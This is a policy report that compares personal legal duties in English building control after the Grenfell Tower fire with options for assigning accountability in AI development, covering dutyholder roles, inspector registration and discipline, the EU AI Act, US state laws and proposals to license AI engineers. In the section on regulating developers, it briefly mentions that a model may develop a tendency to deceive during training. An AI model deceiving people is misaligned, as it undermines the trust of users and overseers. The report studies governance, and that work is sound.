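# Personal legal duties in building control as a model for accountability in AI development

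## Building control before and after the Grenfell Tower fire

In building control, a public or private body checks building work against the building regulations. In England the regulations set minimum standards for matters such as structure, fire safety and drainage, and cover most building work, from a house extension to a tower block. After a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament reformed much of this system through the Building Safety Act 2022. The Act provides for duties on those who commission, design, build and own buildings. It also requires individual inspectors to register and lets prosecutors charge company officers as well as companies.

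AI development has a similar accountability problem, because many people contribute to a model before its release and the law mostly applies to the company that employs them. The English building regime shows what happens when a legislature tries to assign responsibility for safety to particular roles and, in some cases, to particular people.

### What building control does

A building control body first checks a project's plans against the regulations. It then visits the site, at intervals that depend on the risk, to see whether the work matches what the builder proposed. If it finds a breach, it tries to have the work corrected. At the end, it issues a certificate once it has taken reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the building complies. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up on the recommendation of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, describes the process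 this way.

The client, the designers and the contractors remain legally responsible for compliance even after an inspector issues the certificate. The inspector does not guarantee the quality of the work or undertake to find every defect. The panel found that much of the industry nevertheless treats building control as its main safeguard, and then blames inspectors for mistakes that began during design or on site.

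The Building Act 1984 opened building control to private competition. A client could hire an "approved inspector" in place of the local authority. The inspector gave the authority an initial notice and took over most of the checking. At first the only approved inspector was the National House Building Council, best known for its warranties on new homes. Other private firms entered the market after a register opened in 1997, and many clients preferred them for their speed and flexibility. Local authorities kept the enforcement powers, so a private inspector whose client refused to correct a serious breach had to hand the job back to the authority and lose the client.

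In effect, the party being inspected chose and paid its inspector. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that this gave private inspectors a commercial motive that conflicted with their public role, and that local authorities competing for the same work had a similar conflict.

### The fire and the Hackitt review

The fire started on the fourth floor of the 24-storey tower on 14 June 2017. It climbed the outside through combustible cladding, which contractors had fitted during a refurbishment that finished in 2016. The fire spread quickly through the building, and firefighters needed 24 hours to bring it under control, according to the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Building Safety Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). The coroner confirmed 71 deaths, and a former resident died the following January.

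The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, the local council, owned the tower, and its own building control department, not a private inspector, checked that refurbishment. Abolishing private inspection would not have removed this arrangement, which the Building Control Independent Panel treats as a conflict of interest in its own right. In the Panel's view, a council polices the large renovation projects it leads, and a weak or under-resourced inspection team may miss its chance to object or find that the rest of the council ignores its advice.

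In July 2017 the government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, to review the whole system. Hackitt (2018), in *Building a Safer Future*, blamed ignorance of the rules, indifference to safety, weak enforcement and confusion over who was responsible for what. The confusion matters most for this report. So many firms worked on a building, under such ambiguous rules, that nobody was clearly responsible for the result. Regulators often did not enforce the rules, and when they did, the penalties were "so small as to be an ineffective deterrent".

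Hackitt's remedy was that whoever creates a risk should own and manage it. British health and safety law had followed this principle since the 1970s, and she credited the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, which apply it to building sites, with changing behaviour in the construction industry. Her evidence concerned the safety of people who build and maintain buildings, and she argued for extending the principle to the people who live in them. The extension is reasonable but harder to carry out, because a defect in a wall may stay hidden for years after the project team has dispersed, whereas the contractor is still present when an accident happens on site.

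Hackitt made 53 recommendations, and the government accepted all the review's findings. She proposed a stricter regime for residential buildings of ten storeys or more, of which she estimated there were 2,000 to 3,000. Developers would need approval before moving from one stage to the next, and each building would have a digital safety record throughout its life. She thought existing regulators could run the regime jointly and saw no need for a new regulator. She also warned against picking out single measures, since each relied on the others. Her warning also applies to borrowing one part of the regime for another industry, because a duty does little without a regulator able to check it.

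### What the 2022 Act changed

The government consulted on its proposals in 2019 and published a draft bill in July 2020. The Act became law on 28 April 2022. It also deals with leaseholders' repair costs, construction products and architects, but the elements relevant to accountability are a regulator, assigned duties, registration and criminal offences.

Of these, only the registration of inspectors applies to individuals alone. Companies can hold the main assigned duties, and either a company or a person can commit the offences. It is therefore only partly right to say the Act moved duties from firms to named individuals.

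The Act created the Building Safety Regulator, at first within the Health and Safety Executive, and gave it direct control of "higher-risk buildings". These are broadly buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high that contain homes, a wider class than Hackitt had proposed. Clients can no longer choose who provides building control for these buildings, because the regulator is the building control authority. It must approve the design before construction starts and the finished work before anyone moves in. It also oversees building control for all other buildings and encourages competence across the industry.

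The duties follow Hackitt's principle of risk ownership. During design and construction they fall on "dutyholders", such as the client, the principal designer and the principal contractor, and they apply to all work under the building regulations. Once people live in a higher-risk building, an "accountable person" must assess and manage the risks of fire and structural failure. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities says that a dutyholder may be an individual or an organisation, and that the accountable person may be a partnership or a company. Ministers set out much of the detail in later regulations under the Act.

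A registered building inspector is always an individual, who must meet standards of competence and whom the regulator can suspend or strike off. The private firms that used to be approved inspectors must also register, as building control approvers, but an approver can be an organisation or an individual. The law therefore attaches personal professional status more firmly to the people who check building work than to those who commission or carry it out.

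Ignoring a notice to correct or stop unsafe work is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Because a company cannot go to prison, the Act also provides for officer liability, which lets prosecutors charge a director or manager alongside the company if it committed the offence with that person's consent or connivance, or through their neglect.

For most buildings, around 80 private firms still compete with some 250 local authorities for building control work, and clients choose between them. The Building Control Independent Panel saw real progress since 2017, but concluded that nobody designing a system from scratch would let builders select their own regulator. It recommended ending that choice in the long term and moving statutory functions to fewer, larger public bodies. Hackitt also chaired this panel, so its verdict is more a continuation of her 2018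 diagnosis than an independent check on it. The government accepted the panel's overall diagnosis in its initial reply, the *Building Control Independent Panel report government response*.

### Who regulates now

The Building Safety Regulator left the Health and Safety Executive on 27 January 2026 and is now a separate public body under the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government. UK Parliament's *Building Safety* (2026), the minister's statement to the Commons that day, announced work to make the regulator "more proportionate" while keeping safety standards high. Andy Roe, a former London fire commissioner, chairs the new body, and FM Business Daily's *Regulations Announced to Move BSR from HSE* (2025) named Charlie Pugsley as its chief executive.

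The move was meant as a first step towards a single construction regulator. This was the first recommendation of the Inquiry's final report, which wanted one regulator to cover buildings, products and professions and so end the division of responsibility among many bodies. The ministry set out its plan in December 2025 in its *Single construction regulator prospectus* (MHCLG, 2025). It declined to make the new regulator responsible for testing and certifying products, citing possible conflicts of interest, as the roofing trade body NFRC (2026) reported.

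On 9 July 2026 the government confirmed that it would build the single regulator on the existing Building Safety Regulator. Jessica Tresham, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that ministers promised legislation only "as soon as parliamentary time allows" and that the change will not begin before 2028. The Starmer government made these commitments but left office in 2026, so the timetable now depends on its successor.

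On 7 December 2026 the government opened an independent review of the 2022 regime under Professor Jennifer Rubin, according to EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026). The Act requires such a review. Rubin will consider which buildings should count as higher-risk, how the approval points work, and whether the cost of compliance is proportionate to the danger. The final report is due by September 2027. The English model is therefore still changing, and it is too early to treat it as a proven success.

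### The AI terms, and why the comparison is worth making

A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. (In construction, "developer" has an older meaning, a firm that has buildings put up for sale or rent.) A deployer uses an AI system in its own service or work. For example, a hospital that uses a chatbot to sort appointment requests is a deployer, even if it has never trained a model. One company can be both a developer and a deployer. An engineer is an individual who designs, trains, tests or maintains AI systems, usually as an employee. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time.

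AI products, like buildings, are the work of many people and organisations. One team gathers the training data, another trains the model, others test it, and executives decide whether the results are good enough for release. A second company may then adapt the model, and a third may build it into a public service. When the service causes harm, each of them can point to somebody else's contribution, much as the firms behind a tall building could before 2022. Legal duties, where they exist, fall mostly on the organisations. For example, the European Union's AI Act places its main obligations on "providers" (roughly, developers) and deployers, which in practice are nearly always companies or public bodies. An engineer who doubts that a model is safe, or a manager who overrules the doubt, seldom has a separate legal duty to the public. The building regime is useful because its drafters had to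 decide, for each role, whether responsibility should rest only with the firm or extend to a person.

Building inspectors check work against regulations based on long experience of how structures stand up and how fires spread. Developers of frontier models have no comparable settled standards, which limits the analogy and makes it harder to specify what a careful engineer should have done.

### Kinds of liability

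A person who is liable is answerable in law, and the consequences depend on whether the liability is civil or criminal. Civil liability means that a person who has been wronged can claim a remedy, usually money. For example, the owner of a flat that is unfit to live in can sue the builder. The 2022 Act extended the time limit for such claims under the Defective Premises Act 1972 from six years to 15 for future work, and to 30 for work already done. Criminal liability means that the state can prosecute and a court can impose punishment, such as a fine for a contractor who carries on building after the regulator has ordered a halt.

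Liability is fault-based when someone has to prove carelessness, knowledge or intention. For example, a surveyor is liable to the buyer for missing a crack that any competent surveyor would have noticed. Under strict liability, proof of the harm or the breach is enough. If a kettle with defective wiring burns a customer, the manufacturer must compensate them, however careful the factory was.

Strict liability and fault-based liability can each apply in civil or criminal law. Speeding is a strict liability crime because the prosecution need not show that the driver knew the car's speed. An officer's liability under the Building Safety Act is criminal and based on fault, so a director cannot be convicted merely for holding that title when the company breaks the law.

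## Who holds which duty in construction, and who would in AI

England's dutyholder rules took effect on 1 October 2023, when *The Building Regulations etc. (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2023* added them to the existing building regulations. They cover building work of every size, except for a list of minor jobs. RIBA, the architects' professional body, notes that the government modelled the roles on the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, the site safety rules that Hackitt had praised. The two sets of roles are legally separate, but one firm can hold roles in both.

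Because a company may hold any of the roles, the regulations set separate competence tests for individuals and companies. An individual who does design or building work must have the necessary "skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours". A company must have "organisational capability", meaning policies, procedures, systems and resources that keep its people competent and its trainees supervised.

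### From client to contractor

The client is whoever has the work done, such as a housing association that commissions a block of flats. It must plan, manage and monitor the project so that the building complies, which explicitly includes allowing enough time and other resources. It must also tell the designers and contractors what it knows about the building. Before a firm starts work, the client must take all reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the firm is competent. On a higher-risk building, it must also ask whether the firm has had a serious sanction in the past five years, such as a stop notice or a conviction under safety law. It must then keep a written record of how it vetted the principal designer and principal contractor.

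*Changes to the dutyholder regime during design and construction* (Savage, 2026), a guide for surveyors, concludes that the client has ultimate responsibility for compliance. Yet the regulations set no competence test for clients, so a company that has never built anything can commission a tower, provided it takes proper care over whom it hires.

Whoever commissions the work automatically becomes the client. Several clients on one project can agree in writing that one of them will take on most of the duties. When a householder commissions work on their home, such as a kitchen extension, the duties to plan the project and vet the firms pass to the contractor. If there are several contractors, these duties pass to the principal contractor, unless the principal designer agrees in writing to take them on.

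When a project has more than one contractor, or foreseeably will, the client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing. The principal designer must be a designer with control over the design work, and the principal contractor must be a contractor with control over the building work. An outside consultant with no say over the design is therefore unsuitable as principal designer, as Welsh Government's *Design and building work meeting building requirements* (2026) states for a closely similar regime in Wales.

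The principal designer plans, manages and monitors the design, and coordinates the designers so that a building made to their drawings would comply. The principal designer must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that the designers cooperate and meet their own duties. The principal contractor has equivalent duties for the building work. The two must share relevant information and take account of each other's comments on compliance. Anyone who leaves either role has 28 days to give the client a document explaining the arrangements they made, and their successor must review those arrangements. Anyone who holds either role must be competent to carry out these extra duties, and cannot be a trainee.

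If a business client fails to make one of these appointments, it must carry out the duties itself until it does. If a householder fails to make one, the designer in control of the design and the contractor in control of construction take the roles automatically. A sole contractor is automatically the principal contractor, and where that contractor works with several designers, they must agree in writing which of them will lead. Someone therefore always holds the duties, even when no appointment is made, although that may be a client who knows little about construction.

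Ordinary designers and contractors need no formal appointment under these rules, because their duties begin when they take on the work. Savage warns that the definition of design is broad enough to include consultants who do not think of themselves as designers. A designer must not start work until satisfied that the client knows its legal duties. A designer who handles only part of a building must consider the parts that connect with it, and report any concern about compliance to the principal designer. Contractors must likewise report such concerns to the principal contractor, and must supervise and instruct their workers.

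A contractor must ensure that its work complies, whereas a designer must take all reasonable steps to produce a design that would comply. The designer's standard suits AI better, because a team can test a model extensively and still be unable to guarantee how it will behave.

Some of these rules also apply to individual employees. The general duties cover "any person" carrying out design or building work. On that wording, both a salaried engineer and the employer have to meet the competence test. The behaviours required of an individual include refusing work that would break the regulations. Few AI engineers have a comparable legal ground for refusing an instruction.

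### The person a company must designate

A company that becomes principal designer or principal contractor must designate an individual to manage the role for it. It must first take all reasonable steps to satisfy itself that this person can keep the company compliant. A principal contractor must choose someone under its own control, but the English rule for principal designers does not require this.

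A firm keeps its legal duties when it designates an individual for the role. The Welsh Government tells firms that the individual does not become the principal designer or contractor, and that "the legal responsibilities remain with the organisation". The English regulations also give the duties of the role to the appointed firm. When a client notifies the authority of an appointment on an ordinary building, it must name the firm but need not name the designated individual.

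The arrangement is still useful in practice because somebody competent has the job, and after a failure an investigator can ask whom the company chose and why. Separate rules on officer liability determine whether a prosecutor can charge that person.

An AI developer could copy this arrangement with little effort, for example by designating one person to manage safety during a model's training and another to manage its release. But this would have little effect if the company could overrule or replace either of them whenever a deadline approached. The English regulations give designated individuals no special protection against this.

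### The accountable person

Once people live in a higher-risk building, responsibility depends on who owns the common parts and who must repair them. Under section 72 of the *Building Safety Act 2022*, anyone who owns any of the common parts, such as the structure, the exterior or the staircases, is an accountable person. Someone who owns no part of the building but must repair the common parts, under a lease or by law, can also be an accountable person. The role applies without an appointment, so an owner cannot avoid it by not appointing anyone.

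A building may have several accountable persons, each answerable for their own part of it. Section 73 of the *Building Safety Act 2022* makes one of them the principal accountable person, normally whoever owns or must repair the structure and exterior. If the parties disagree, they or the regulator can ask a tribunal to decide. The principal accountable person is usually an organisation, according to *Safety in high-rise residential buildings* (2024), the government's guidance for owners.

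Besides assessing the risks, accountable persons must take steps to prevent an incident and limit the harm if one happens. The principal accountable person must also register the building, prepare a safety case report (a written account of its main risks and how the owner controls them), and run systems for reporting incidents and handling complaints. Anyone who lacks the competence for this work must appoint someone who has it and keep checking that person's performance. A British standard, PAS 8673, describes the skills required, but following it does not guarantee that an owner has complied with the law.

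An owner who hires a managing agent to do the work remains accountable for it. A management company that must repair the lobbies under a lease is an accountable person, but a firm that maintains them under an ordinary contract is not. An organisation may name an individual as the regulator's point of contact without making that individual accountable.

### The building safety manager who never arrived

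The original Building Safety Bill would have put a particular manager in charge more directly. It required owners of high-rise blocks to appoint a building safety manager, who would support the accountable person in running the building day to day. CIBSE Journal, a magazine for building services engineers, recorded that the role came from Hackitt's review.

The government dropped the plan for building safety managers because of the cost. Inside Housing's *Government scraps building safety manager under raft of Building Safety Bill amendments* put salaries at roughly £60,000 a year, which leaseholders, who own their flats on long leases, expected to pay through their charges. On 29 March 2022 the minister told the Lords that there were better ways to meet the Bill's duties than hiring highly paid managers for individual buildings, and that owners whose existing arrangements kept residents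 safe had no reason to change them (Parallel Parliament, *Building Safety Bill Debate*, 2022). The Commons accepted the removal on 20 April, according to CICES's *Building Safety Bill Update*. By then many social landlords had hired people for the role.

The same debate covered residents who run their own blocks through a company, often as unpaid directors. A government amendment would remove the unpaid directors' personal criminal liability under that part of the Act if the company appointed a paid professional director for building safety. The company would remain liable. Ministers evidently thought it unfair to hold volunteers personally liable once a professional had taken on the job.

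The argument about cost is much weaker for frontier AI. A £60,000 salary is a noticeable expense for the residents of one tower, but it would be trivial for a developer that spends billions of pounds and has millions of users. The argument would be stronger for a small clinic or school that deploys someone else's model.

### The roles side by side

The AI column in this table gives the closest practical match, which may have no legal duty at present.

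| Construction role | Main duty | If nobody makes an appointment | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Allow enough time and resources; choose competent firms | The role follows from commissioning the work | The organisation that orders a system and sets its budget and deadline |
| Principal designer | Coordinate the design so that the building would comply | A business client must do the job | The firm that controls the design of the finished system |
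| Designer | Take all reasonable steps towards a compliant design; report concerns | The duty comes with the work | Those who choose the data, training methods and safeguards |
| Principal contractor | Coordinate the building work | A business client must do the job | The firm that assembles the system and prepares it for use |
| Contractor | Ensure that its own work complies; supervise workers | The duty comes with the work | Data suppliers, software integrators and hosting firms |
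| Designated individual | Manage a principal role on a company's behalf | The company has broken the rule, but still holds the role | A safety or release manager |
| Accountable person | Manage fire and structural risks while people live there | The role follows from ownership or a duty to repair | The deployer, together with any developer that still controls the model |
| Building safety manager (dropped) | Support the accountable person day to day | Never became law | A full-time safety manager for a system in use |

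### Whom AI law binds now

The main duties in the EU's AI Act fall on providers and deployers. A company that has someone else develop a system and puts it on the market under its own name is also a provider. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties.

Many of the most relevant duties have not yet taken effect. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as sorting job applicants, and the later one to AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

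Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people resemble the designated individual in construction, because they receive a task while the legal duty stays with the organisation. However, they oversee a system already in use, whereas a principal designer's designated individual is involved before anything gets built.

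American state AI laws focus on companies at the frontier. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents (Center Forward, 2026). New York passed its similar RAISE Act. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also requires an independent audit of safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does. Dunne adds that in June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, published a draft bill that would make the three states' approach federal.

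According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, these laws share a core requirement that a developer write, publish and follow a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check them. The initial demands are modest, since much of SB 53 turns into law what the large developers already claimed to do, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out.

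California's law also has a high threshold. It aims to prevent "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A model that harms patients one at a time, in different hospitals, could do a lot of damage without any single event reaching the threshold.

California's SB 53 deals with employees mainly as whistleblowers, protecting those who report a danger from retaliation. In England, a building designer who sees a compliance problem in neighbouring work must report it. The English rule is formally stronger because staying silent breaches the designer's duty. It probably works best alongside the Californian protection, since people who fear dismissal may stay quiet even when they have a duty to report.

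### The case for regulating the developer as a whole

The English regime uses a building's height to decide when the strictest rules apply. AI has no equally stable measurement. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) starts from this problem and argues that the law should apply to large developers as companies instead of to particular models or uses.

A rule based on models needs some property to determine which models it covers. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with a cost threshold added later. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better largely because it spent longer reasoning before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, though its training almost certainly fell below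 the threshold. Using dangerous behaviour as the trigger instead would give developers a reason not to look for it.

Rules based on use have a different weakness. A tendency to deceive, for example, may develop during training, and the business that later uses the model is unlikely to detect it. Such rules can also spread the burden very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a Texas bill, HB 1709, could have required a small company to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

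They would therefore regulate the developer. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The list of such companies changes more slowly than the list of models, and officials can follow it without technical expertise. Such a rule can also cover dangers not tied to any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

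A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. Their response is weaker on the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models from smaller developers, and they admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

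Their argument for starting with the developer is persuasive, because only the developer can see and change what happens in training. It establishes which company must answer, but not who inside the company should do so. They mention, without endorsing, the option of a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. A rule about designated individuals would fit their scheme in the same way, since the company would hold the duty and have to choose someone competent to manage it.

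### A hospital assistant, duty by duty

Suppose a French hospital wants an AI assistant to help rank emergency patients by urgency. A Californian developer has trained a general-purpose frontier model. A medical software supplier trains it further on patient records, adds instructions and safeguards, and connects it to the hospital's computers. Nurses then use its rankings to decide whom a doctor sees first.

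Under duties like those in construction, the hospital would be the client. It would have to allow enough time for a proper trial, check the supplier's competence, and describe its patients accurately, including how many speak little French. Managers who cut a three-month trial to two weeks to save money would be failing in the client's central duty.

The supplier would be the principal designer, because it controls how the finished assistant works. It would also be the principal contractor if it installs the system. It would have to designate a competent individual for each role, and might choose a doctor with experience of emergency medicine for the design role. A firm that labels the patient records or hosts the software would be a contractor, with a duty to do its own part properly and report problems it notices in adjoining work.

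The frontier developer's role is harder to determine. It designed the most important component, which suggests a designer's duty to give the supplier enough information about the model's limits. But it made the model for thousands of customers and may never have heard of this hospital, so it is more like the manufacturer of a standard cladding panel than the architect of a particular tower. The English regulations define a designer by reference to actual building work, so a manufacturer of standard panels would probably fall outside the role. Copying the dutyholder system alone could therefore leave out the company with the most knowledge and resources, and lawmakers would need a separate duty for it.

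Once the assistant is in use, the hospital is the natural accountable person. It can hire the supplier to monitor the rankings, but it could not transfer its responsibility to the supplier by contract. If the developer can change the underlying model remotely, it should also be an accountable person, for the part that only it can repair. Applied literally, the English tie-break would make the developer the principal accountable person, because the model is the closest thing the assistant has to a structure. That would be a poor result for patients, who need someone at the hospital to answer their complaints. An AI version should give the principal role to the organisation that deals with the public, and require the developer to warn that organisation before changing the model.

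Present law covers part of this. Emergency triage is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so from December 2027 the supplier will have the duties of a provider and the hospital those of a deployer. The developer must already tell companies that build on its model about the model's capabilities and limits. In California the developer must also publish its safety framework, but if the assistant sends a woman with a heart attack to the back of the queue, the harm to her would be far below the state's threshold for catastrophe.

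### Where the roles stop fitting

The construction roles are based on the assumption that a project usually involves several firms. CIAT's *Building Safety Act*, a guide from the professional body for architectural technologists, confirms that one organisation may hold more than one role if it has the competence. The regulations also expressly allow a client to be a designer or contractor. A frontier developer typically fills almost all the roles. It decides to train a model, sets the deadline, designs and builds the system, runs many of the tests and approves the release.

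Much of the regime then loses its effect. The client's duty to vet the designer becomes a duty to vet its own company, and a designer who reports to the principal designer is reporting to a colleague with the same employer and perhaps the same bonus scheme. The rule that the client must step in when an appointment is missing also achieves nothing, because the client is the same company. The council at Grenfell Tower had a version of this problem because it inspected its own building, and the 2022 Act addressed it for higher-risk buildings by introducing an outside regulator.

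A frontier developer could make one executive answerable for the schedule and another for safety, each with their own staff. This would make it easier to see who overruled whom, but neither would be independent because both would still work for the same chief executive. An outside check like the Illinois audit would still be necessary.

Construction also has a handover, when the contractors finish and the accountable person takes charge of a building that will mostly stay as it is. An AI developer may keep altering a model for years while people use it, so the design and occupation duties have to apply at the same time.

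Open-weight models create the opposite difficulty, because the developer gives up control. It publishes the numerical values that make a model work, and anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The developer doesn't know who has copies and cannot recall or repair them. A partial answer, based on the rule for accountable persons, is to make whoever runs the model responsible for it. That is reasonable for a bank or a hospital that can afford to test what it downloads.

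The same duty is much less reasonable for a hobbyist or a two-person charity, who could not find a flaw introduced in training, just as a tenant could not find a missing fire barrier inside a wall. English building law protects householders by moving most of the client's planning and vetting duties to a professional working on the project. With a downloaded model there may be no such professional, and the developer's last chance to prevent harm is before it publishes the weights.

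## Registering inspectors, and the case for licensing AI engineers

A registered building inspector who does the job badly can be barred from working as one for any employer. Registration therefore binds individuals more directly than any other part of the reform, and it is a natural starting point for judging proposals to license AI engineers.

### How an inspector registers

Registration opened in October 2023. It applies to everyone who does building control work in England, for a council or a private firm, on buildings of any size. An applicant first chooses from the classes in the Building Safety Regulator's *Building inspector competence framework (BICoF)*.

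| Class | Role | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trainee | Any work, but only under a suitably registered inspector |
| 2 | Inspector | Standard buildings under 18 metres |
| 3 | Inspector | Buildings of any height, including unusual designs and, with the right category, higher-risk buildings |
| 4 | Technical manager | Managing a team, in addition to class 2 or 3 |

Classes 2 and 3 have further categories, based mainly on a building's height and use. For example, an inspector whose registration covers only homes under 11 metres cannot inspect a 15-metre block of flats unsupervised.

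Inspectors in classes 2, 3 and 4 need a valid assessment from an independent scheme that the regulator has approved. The framework covers nine subjects, including law, building technology, inspection and ethics. It suggests a degree-level qualification or equivalent training for class 3, while a lower qualification may be enough for class 2. Trainees do not need the assessment.

The Building Safety Regulator registers applicants who meet its criteria and can attach conditions, such as further training. Registered inspectors must follow its *Code of conduct for registered building inspectors* (2024), keep their assessment valid and keep evidence of their competence.

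"Registered building inspector" is a protected title, and using it to deceive is an offence. The law also reserves the work, so only inspectors of the right class may carry out "restricted activities" (broadly, assessing plans and inspecting building work). A council or private firm takes certain formal decisions, called "restricted functions", in its own name, but anyone who advises it on them must also hold the right registration. An inspector who works outside their registration without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. If the law protected only the title, a firm could give unregistered people the same work under a different job title.

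### What the code asks of an inspector

Inspectors are personally accountable for their own decisions and for any work they supervise. An inspector who finds a breach of the building regulations must use the available legal powers to have it corrected, and must report the work to the relevant authority if the breach is not corrected within a reasonable time. An inspector with a conflict of interest must declare it and stop work on the project.

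Inspectors must consider whether they have enough time and resources before they agree to a job, and raise any concern with their employer. They must also tell the regulator within 14 days if they learn of conduct that may breach the code or the separate rules for private firms. This wording is broad enough to cover a colleague's or employer's conduct as well as their own.

Before work begins, the client must receive a letter naming the responsible inspector. The firm can later assign someone else, but the client and any investigator can find out whose judgement the firm relied on. A construction company's designated individual does not need this kind of registration and so cannot lose it.

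### How the regulator disciplines inspectors

Anyone can raise a concern about an inspector. The Building Safety Regulator can suspend the inspector for up to three months while it investigates, according to *Registered building inspectors*, its guide to misconduct cases. It must first decide that the allegation may be true and would be serious enough to end the inspector's registration.

If the investigation suggests that a sanction is likely, the case enters a two-stage procedure that the Building Safety Regulator (2026) published on 23 July. The inspector receives the evidence and has 28 days to respond. A disciplinary officer then reads the papers in private and either decides the case or refers it to a panel. The officer is likely to refer it if the alleged misconduct caused harm, happened repeatedly or could lead to the inspector losing their registration.

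The panel consists of a legally qualified chair, a registered inspector of class 2 or above, and a third person who is not an inspector. None of them may have ties to the accused inspector or have taken part in the investigation. They normally decide cases from the documents alone, but the officer can order a hearing, usually by video, when someone needs to test disputed evidence. At the hearing, the accused inspector may bring a lawyer or union representative and, with the chair's permission, question witnesses.

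At both stages the regulator has to prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than for a crime. Misconduct includes any failure to meet the code's standards, so the regulator can act before a building fails.

If the regulator proves its case, the officer or panel first considers an alternative such as training. Otherwise, they can impose one or more of these sanctions:

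| Sanction | Limit | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Financial penalty | £10,000, except in exceptional cases | After the time for an appeal, or the appeal itself, has ended |
| Variation of registration | Restrictions or conditions on the inspector's work | After the time for an appeal, or the appeal itself, has ended |
| Suspension | Two years | For the period stated in the order |
| Cancellation | Lasts until the person successfully reapplies | On the date stated in the order |

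The starting point for a fine is £1,500 in a minor case, £5,000 in a medium one and £8,500 in a serious one. The panel can adjust it for factors such as an early admission or an attempt to obstruct the investigation. A private building control firm can normally be fined up to 5% of its annual turnover. For an individual, suspension or cancellation is probably a greater threat than the fine, because it stops them earning a living as an inspector. Inspectors have 21 days to appeal to the property tribunal in England or a magistrates' court in Wales.

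The procedure covers inspectors and private firms but not councils. If a council's managers gave an inspector far too many projects, the inspector could face a panel, but the regulator would have to use other powers against the council. The panel may treat someone else's actions as a mitigating factor, which would help the inspector but not penalise the managers. This gap is serious because a council's inspectors had checked the work at Grenfell Tower.

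The regulator's guidance and disciplinary procedure do not include the number of inspectors it has registered or sanctioned, so they cannot show how well the system deters poor work or whether it has caused a shortage. A shortage is plausible because experienced inspectors may retire instead of taking an assessment, and those who stay can work only within their categories. The trainee class reduces this risk by letting newcomers work while they learn. A government that wanted to copy the system for AI would need to count the qualified workforce before making registration compulsory.

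### Sharma's case for a licensed profession

England registers the people who check buildings, so the closest AI equivalent would be a licence for outside evaluators and auditors. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, goes further and proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI systems. The proposal draws on the older professions, especially medicine.

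The argument for licensing AI engineers begins with bad engineering during the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the virus, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. Sharma cites a review of 62 models for diagnosis and prognosis that found none fit for clinical use, although hospitals were already using such tools on patients. Sharma blames engineers who lacked the necessary skills and companies that rewarded speed.

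Regulators often lack the expertise to catch these mistakes, and people harmed by them have had little success in court. A profession could write its own detailed technical rules and update them as the science changed. AI engineers would need approved training and a licence, and a board could fine, suspend or expel those who broke its rules. Sharma would leave academic research and informal open-source work outside the licence, because those engineers do not sell a product or service to the public.

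A licensed engineer would owe a duty to the public as well as to an employer. People harmed by an AI system could sue its engineers for malpractice even without a contract, and the engineers could not use terms of service to avoid liability. A disciplinary board could also punish careless work when a lawsuit would fail for technical legal reasons.

Sharma's main example is the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The primary engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee disagreed and held that the engineer who approves the final design with their seal is responsible for every structural element in it. Sharma would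 apply the same rule to AI, making whoever gives a product its final approval responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

Such a rule would make it much harder for people to shift blame to each other. An engineer can check a walkway against known loads, but nobody who approves a frontier model can inspect all its training data or predict every answer it will give. The rule would be fair only if the board asked whether the person had made the right checks, and if that person had the power to stop the release. Otherwise, a company could give the job to a junior employee who would take the blame.

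Malpractice law would also protect careful engineers. In an ordinary negligence case, an American jury decides what a reasonable person would have done, but in a malpractice case it must compare the defendant's work with the profession's customary practice, as other experts describe it. A doctor who follows a recognised treatment is not negligent merely because the patient dies or because most doctors would have chosen a different treatment. Sharma thinks AI engineers need similar protection because some errors are unavoidable and experts often disagree.

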